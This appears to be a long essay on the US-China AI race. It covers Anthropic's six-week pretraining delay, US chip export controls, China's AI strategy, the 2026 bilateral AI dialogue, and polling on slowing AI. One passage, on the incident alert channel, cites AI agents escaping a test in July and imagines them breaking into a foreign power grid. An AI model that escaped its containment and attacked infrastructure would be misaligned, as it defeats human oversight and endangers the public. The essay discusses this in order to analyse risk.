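On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

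If capability doubled every four months, a competitor that kept working would be about 1.3 times as capable at the end of those six weeks as at the start. If it doubled every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, that figure would be about 2.6. The same delay would put a company much further behind in the kind of race where safety is most urgent.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was still not good enough in January.

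The same day, OpenAI published an essay in which Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported that the company wrote it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control of the future. The statement is striking because OpenAI began with the aim of getting to AGI before Google, but it doesn't commit the company to stop at any particular point.

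#### Doubts about the restraint

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when to end the pause. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Still, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

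Companies also have commercial reasons to slow down. Better security protects a company's lead from thieves, so even a company that only wanted to win might delay a model to improve security. An AI that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. Training each new model costs more than the last, so investors may welcome a slower race. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the shares were joining an important index that day and some funds had to buy them.

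Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

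### Can a racer slow down?

The events of 2026 show that AI companies can delay their models for a few weeks or months and still compete, although people in a race often say they can't slow down because somebody else will win. OpenAI paused its most capable models and Anthropic postponed its next one, and neither company collapsed or fell out of the race. Anthropic had given up even more earlier in the year. According to Amodei, it held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

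A company three months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be in front, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict, since a leader can take some precautions without falling behind. If it paused for two years, it would almost certainly lose its lead, and perhaps also the customers and investors who pay for its safety research. Both companies want rules that would make competitors slow down too. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat it as a cartel.

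In February Anthropic refused to promise that it would pause alone, but in the autumn it delayed a model without waiting for other companies. The promise would have been more valuable to competitors than the delay, because a company that can end its pause whenever it likes gives them little reason to relax. The independent evaluators could help if the companies let them confirm that a pause is real.

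The best test would be whether a company keeps waiting after it has fallen behind. Anthropic may face that choice in January if its security still isn't good enough and a competitor has released a better model.

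## How the belief entered American and Chinese policy

OpenAI and Anthropic want rules for their competitors that only governments can impose, but many American politicians refuse to impose them because they think China would win if the United States hesitated. In September 2026 a group of Democrats asked the House of Representatives to delay its recess and pass safeguards. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the country "will lose the race to China" if it rushes regulations into law, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

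Johnson didn't say what the winner would get. American officials have used "race" to mean a contest to build AGI or superintelligence first, to have the strongest AI industry, or to sell the most chips and software abroad. The first-mover belief is about superintelligence, so much of what they have said about racing doesn't depend on it.

| American decision or statement | What it was about | What it changed |
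|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Advanced chips, with AGI as one concern among several | Cut China off from the best AI chips |
| Congressional commission's report, November 2024 | AGI | Nothing directly, since the commission only gives advice |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI in general | Pushed for fewer rules, faster building and more exports |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | AI for scientific research | Reorganised government laboratories, without new money of its own |
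| Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", September 2026 | AI in general | Nothing by itself, though it signalled that he would resist a slowdown |

### The chip controls

The belief probably had its greatest influence on export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that being a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

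Transformer, relying on a WIRED investigation, reports that the controls came partly from worry about AGI and from the belief that the first country to achieve it would gain irreversible dominance. WIRED traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who still wants to build a lead over China and use it to put safety first. After ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls, officials became more worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly.

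These careers show that officials knew the argument about AGI, but not how much weight they gave it. The administration publicly justified the controls by saying that China could use the chips for weapons and surveillance. Many people who had never heard of a decisive strategic advantage would have supported the controls for those reasons alone. But the controls are hard to explain as a favour to industry, because they cost Nvidia and other American companies sales that they badly wanted.

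### From AGI to "global dominance"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to adopting Aschenbrenner's argument. In November 2024, five months after he published it, the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). It also recommended long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies. Congress did not set up the proposed programme in the following year.

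Donald Trump returned to the White House two months after the report, and several of his advisers did not expect AGI soon. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, said that expecting AGI soon had been a harmful distraction and that events had "effectively proven" the expectation wrong. The administration still talked about a race with China, but it now defined winning mostly in terms of market share. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

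The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, follows Sacks's definition. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House wanted to remove regulations, discourage states from passing their own, build data centres faster, and get the government, especially the Department of Defense, to buy more AI. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the accompanying shift in trade policy, from keeping the best hardware away from rivals to exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world.

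In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite such exceptions as evidence that the American government has not consistently been racing. A country that wants customers has reason to sell chips to its rival, but if Trump had believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, allowing the sale would have meant helping China build it first.

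Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. He directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers could train models for problems such as fusion and new materials. The work depends on funding from Congress. The mission sounds like the project that the commission wanted, because Trump declared in the order that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the order does not require anyone to build AGI.

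Private companies pay for most of the work on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. That private investment is nearly 0.4 per cent of national output, about the share that the United States spent on the atomic bomb in 1944. Much of the investment paid for ordinary products, but some paid for attempts to build AGI. A president who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI could therefore achieve much of that aim by leaving companies alone.

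On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" in a social media post and said that only China was happy about them. He did not mention superintelligence. He was using China as a reason not to regulate AI, as were senior Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

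### How companies promoted the race

Technology companies had been telling Washington for years that the United States was in a race with China. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the companies did this and what they wanted in return. The Transformer article summarising much of this work draws on newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress, companies' submissions to the government, and interviews with specialists on China.

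Some companies that warned about Chinese AI also sought government contracts or funding. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. On the day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

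Others wanted to avoid regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including as a reason to let companies train AI on copyrighted work.

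Companies also paid for influence more directly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that might help China gain AI superiority. Several officials had worked for AI companies or their investors. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

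This is good evidence that the race story was useful to the people who told it, but weaker evidence that it changed what the government did, because nobody knows what politicians would have decided without it. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the warnings about China. The governor then vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest models.

The companies also disagree about what a race with China requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's view suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them. Someone could hold either view sincerely, but a government evidently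 can't choose between these policies based only on the goal of beating China.

The Transformer article quotes the companies' public statements at length but includes no reply from them to the study's conclusions. It acknowledges that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer and so has ties to the network the study criticises.

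Other critics have reached similar conclusions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies several assumptions that senators and witnesses shared, including "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. These critics favor more regulation, though, just as the companies mostly favor less.

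### Conviction or excuse?

Sometimes the order of events shows that the stated reason for a decision came after it. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety tests of their largest models. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. Sacks then said R1 proved Trump right to revoke an order that had held American companies back. But the Republican Party had promised the previous July to repeal the order, so R1 can't have been the reason.

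Companies also made the same argument about different technologies. Zuckerberg used it for facial recognition in 2018, when hardly anyone in Congress was thinking about AGI, and companies later used it for chatbots, copyright and data centres. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" gets things done. If so, lobbyists would have brought up China whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

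The chip controls of 2022 are the strongest evidence that the first-mover belief shaped American policy. Officials who had thought about AGI chose the policy that follows from this belief, even though it was expensive and some of the largest American companies opposed it. But the belief was probably one reason among several, and the United States might well have restricted chips for military reasons alone.

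The belief that superintelligence will bring lasting dominance seems to have strengthened the chip controls and inspired one recommendation that Congress ignored. It did much less to cause Trump's deregulation, since some of the officials responsible didn't expect AGI soon. Most of the officials probably did fear China, but many also disliked regulation, had worked with companies that wanted less of it, and hoped for economic growth, so they would probably have followed much the same policy even if China had been far behind.

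Claims about the race can have consequences even when they are excuses. A president who has told voters that the AI race will decide which country prevails will find it awkward to support a pause later, even if he comes to fear the technology. Chinese officials also have to decide how to respond to American statements without knowing which are sincere.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans largely invented the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. He calls the story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. He repeats the point in the headline of an article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

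China's official plans mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its main aim is to get AI into factories, hospitals and other workplaces, partly because the population is ageing. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a weak commitment. The government's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which let the first country that used it rule all the others.

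Translation adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An American who reads "AGI" in the English translation of a Chinese document may think of a machine that replaces scientists, while the official who wrote it may have meant software that works in many industries.

Chinese companies are also spending far less on AI than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is much smaller than China's technology giants. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Transformer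 also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. They may mean it, as the founders of OpenAI did. But several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science, both think an AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

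People who think China is racing can also point to American accusations of theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If the accusation is true, it shows that China doesn't want to be far behind, but not that it wants to be first, because a "fast follower" of the kind Karl Mueller describes would steal models too.

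Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs thinks the race is real for the United States and China. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them, because having the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them leads the world. He thinks other countries are in a different contest, where they can do well without building frontier models. But he also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models close the gap with the leaders within months. If that continues, being first gives either country a lead of only a few months. Späth expects whether it continues to depend on whether companies can stop others from copying their best models.

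#### Choice or necessity

China may be spending less on giant models because its leaders want something other than superintelligence, or because it can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that China's strategy suits its strengths, such as a large industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data. But with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on scale even if they wanted superintelligence.

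If China isn't racing to build superintelligence because it lacks chips, the American export controls are working and lifting them might start the race. If China has other priorities, the controls achieve less and give its leaders a reason to change those priorities. The best evidence will come when Chinese factories can make enough good chips. If the government then uses them to build a few enormous training clusters, it probably wanted to all along, or American policy has persuaded it to.

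Public documents could also be misleading, as the Soviet promise to give up biological weapons was. An AI project would be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme in some ways, since it would need huge amounts of electricity and many of the country's best engineers. But China has large data centres for other purposes, and its government could use some of them for a secret project without building anything new.

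Xi Jinping publicly warned of a "loss of control" over AI in June 2026, and a month later called on countries to keep AI under human control, CBS News reports. These warnings show that he has at least heard the argument, but not that he will hold back from the race, since the heads of American AI companies gave similar warnings while they were racing.

On the public evidence, China is competing hard to be a leading AI power, but its government doesn't appear to be trying to build superintelligence before everyone else. That could change within a few months, and the rest of the world might not notice immediately.

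### How Beijing reads American policy

Chinese officials have often treated American safety arguments as arguments for American dominance. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible so that they would be able to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that China's government rejects calls for a slowdown because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

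That suspicion is understandable because a proposal to keep China behind and then slow down would leave China behind for longer. An American who proposes this may sincerely want time for safety research, but a Chinese official cannot know how the United States would use the extra time. This is a commitment problem like the one Fearon described, but over months of AI progress instead of territory.

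American policy can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. In July 2025 Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one comment from one meeting, but it illustrates how a security dilemma gets worse, because Chinese officials could interpret American talk of winning as a threat.

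The chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese companies adapted by using the weaker chips still permitted, building models that need less computing power, and improving their software. According to Phenomenal World, the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to verify because Chinese companies would have improved their software anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips.

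Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. The commentators expected more American controls and thought these would only make China more self-sufficient.

In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, warns of a snowball effect in which the United States tries harder to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could trigger a conflict and prevent a global agreement on safety. So far, though, China has responded mostly by restricting exports of minerals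 that American industry needs.

China has reacted to the latest controls with fair restraint. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

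One reason may be that Chinese officials, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, blame the controls on divisions within the administration and regard Trump as their best hope of stopping further curbs. Trump gave them some grounds for this hope when he told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese leader who expects to buy good chips later has less reason to do something desperate now.

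### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and returned to the subject under Trump during their dispute over chips. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm it. On 25 September, after Xi came to Washington, the two sides publicly agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

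The American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because it covers everything from chatbots to weapons. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and now calls the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. The two official texts, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the Chinese government wrote "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

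The renaming makes American statements easier to misunderstand. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that Americans had just invented SI and led the world in it. Taken literally, his statement would mean the United States had already built what other countries fear. The Chinese text from September suggests that officials in Beijing know what he means, but they might be less sure in a crisis.

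Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected America and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences and said they would go on competing.

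The alert channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose that AI agents escaped from a test in California, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials might think that America had attacked them. With a direct channel, an American official could tell them at once that it was an accident and help them stop it. The channel would be less useful against distrust, because Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe him, and a government that had planned such an attack would also call it an accident.

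Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But its limits are unclear. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first version of the agreement but not the second.

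If both armed forces kept to the agreement, it would reduce the danger that haste leads to automated decisions about war, but it would not slow the development of more capable AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety.

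At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. Its main commitments don't include a promise to slow down, though an auditor might help show that a company had kept such a promise.

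Some experts think smaller steps are more realistic than a joint slowdown. Ng suggests that the two countries share advice on cybersecurity, work together to keep AI away from terrorists, and let lower-level officials exchange technical information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. Neither idea requires much trust. But safety in parallel works best for precautions that don't make a country fall behind in the race, and the most important precautions might do that.

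The AI dialogue also depends on wider relations between the United States and China. China broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the dispute over chips ends the truce, China might suspend the AI talks too, at a time when both sides would have more reason to fear each other.

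## What surveys, experiments and war games show

Trump says that slowing down would help China win. Opinion polls can measure how many Americans share that worry and whether they think it outweighs the dangers of going fast. Polls are less useful for finding out how believing in a first-mover advantage changes what people do. To learn that, researchers have to give different people different information, or put them in an imaginary race, and watch how they act.

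### Most Americans would like AI to slow down

In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. The pace was about right for 27 per cent and too slow for 8 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar figure for protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

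The poll is a poor guide to what people would sacrifice, because respondents could call every goal very important. It also doesn't show that they fear a race. A truck driver the reporters interviewed worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A science teacher from Utah came closer to fearing a race when she criticised the attitude, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

The firm Bryson Gillette conducted the best-known poll about banning superintelligence, questioning 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition that October. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Bryson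 Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34 per cent who would allow it if it were safe. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible.

Most people have probably never thought much about this question, so the pollsters explained it first. They used "superhuman AI" to mean superintelligence, and told respondents that many researchers expected it within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but the 64 per cent still describes what people think after a short briefing. The two cautious answers also left out what the United States should do if another country carried on.

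Elsewhere in the poll, 59 per cent of respondents called foreign competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 65 per cent called the concentration of power in whoever creates it a good reason not to. Those figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of respondents must have given both answers.

Roussel and colleagues use the Future of Life Institute's poll as evidence that the public supports a moratorium, and mistakenly add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. The main result of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, conducted in May 2023 and reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), was that 61 per cent of respondents believed AI could threaten civilisation, which someone can believe without wanting a ban.

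Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about AI again in August 2025, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67 per cent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately couldn't control, and 68 per cent wanted the government to regulate it for public safety. Ipsos' release contains no question about banning superintelligence. The two Reuters/Ipsos polls are good evidence of worry and of support for regulation, but the figure for support for a ban comes from a single poll by an organisation that campaigns for a ban.

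### Questions that mention China

Americans seem less willing to slow AI development in some polls that mention a rival. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and shared the results with TIME for *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month, in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

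| Poll | What people had to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or going as fast as possible to be first | 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Using America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or outpacing China to gain a decisive advantage | 50 per cent preferred to stop everyone and 23 per cent to outpace China |
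| Politico, in Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk | Split |
| YouGov, for CBS News | Whether the United States needs to develop AI faster than China | Most said yes, but most also wanted AI to slow down |

The AI Policy Institute described a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools away from America's enemies, so even someone who was afraid of China could easily choose it. Politico presented caution as something that might cause the United States to fall behind, and the public divided. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead. The answers to the CBS News poll are consistent only if China develops AI even more slowly than a more cautious United States would.

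These polls were taken two years apart and used different samples, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. A proper test would give each version of a question to a random half of the same sample. American pollsters did something like this in 1948, when the rival was the Soviet Union. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported that about 37 per cent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States if they were asked that question first, compared with 73 per cent if they had just been asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters.

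People seem to think about fairness between rivals when a question prompts them to. If the same is true of AI, more Americans might support a pause if first asked whether China should pause. A pollster who mentions only what the United States could lose would then underestimate support for a joint slowdown, and one who doesn't mention China at all would overestimate support for slowing down alone.

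#### How much people care about leading

RAND asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent gave it a 10 and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public resoundingly agrees that AI is a contest the country must win.

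A year later, in June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question, but with answer options in words. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important and 22 per cent not very important or not important at all. The top two groups add up to 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72. Opinion may have hardly changed, but people who answered "somewhat important" don't seem to see a contest that the country must win.

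Neither question measures the first-mover belief. Someone could want American leadership because it would bring good jobs, without believing the winner would rule the world. RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead comes from feelings about China rather than fears about AI. The evidence is only a correlation, but the inference fits Samm Sacks's remark that mentioning China gets things done in Washington.

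Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, and only 12 per cent think the United States is. 18 per cent call the two countries about equal, and a third aren't sure. Most comparisons of the best models put American companies in front, so the public may be overestimating a rival, as it did in the missile gap. Some people may have been thinking of robots or power stations, though, where China is stronger. Even a president who knows the United States is ahead might feel pressure to hurry from voters who think it is losing.

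That pressure would be stronger on a Republican. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over saying so and 26 per cent of those under 30.

#### Britain and China

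A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025 also found that 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. YouGov ran the poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The United Kingdom isn't a leading competitor in the race, so its citizens may feel they would give up less under a ban than people in the leading countries would.

Chinese opinion is harder to compare. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of many countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about everyday products, and people who like such products could still fear an arms race or want a ban on superintelligence.

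### Does hearing about a race change people's minds?

An experiment can show how a message affects the opinions that polls record, whether people already held those opinions or formed them on the spot. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) described such an experiment, which YouGov ran on 2,000 American adults in June 2018.

Everyone read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of these messages:

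- an argument that the United States should invest more to stay ahead of China
- a warning that a race could cause catastrophic accidents with weapons that nobody fully understood
- an appeal to humanity's common interest

They then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two policies were almost uncorrelated.

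The warning about accidents reduced support for military investment. The other messages, including the argument for staying ahead, had little effect. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to warn about a race, since describing the danger did not make the public more eager to join one. Zhang concludes that a warning has to explain the trade-off, because people otherwise assume they can have both an arms build-up and cooperation.

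The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that people still support conflicting policies. Respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, but 52 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development. They were probably a small part of the sample, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Zhang's experiment is a weak test of the fear that belief in a race is dangerous. Even the comparison group had read that a race was starting, so the experiment can't show the effect of that news alone. The messages were about military AI rather than superintelligence, and none varied whether the winner would dominate forever. Participants read a paragraph once, in a year when hardly any of them had used a chatbot. Still, they took advanced AI seriously, giving on average a 54 per cent chance that machines would do most economically useful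 work better than a typical human within ten years, and they expected this to do more harm than good.

### Playing similar games for money

The race models assume that people do what is best for them given what they expect others to do. Experimenters can test this by paying volunteers according to how well they do in a simple game. Economists and political scientists have studied the same strategic problems for decades without mentioning AI. Their volunteers follow the models in some ways but not others.

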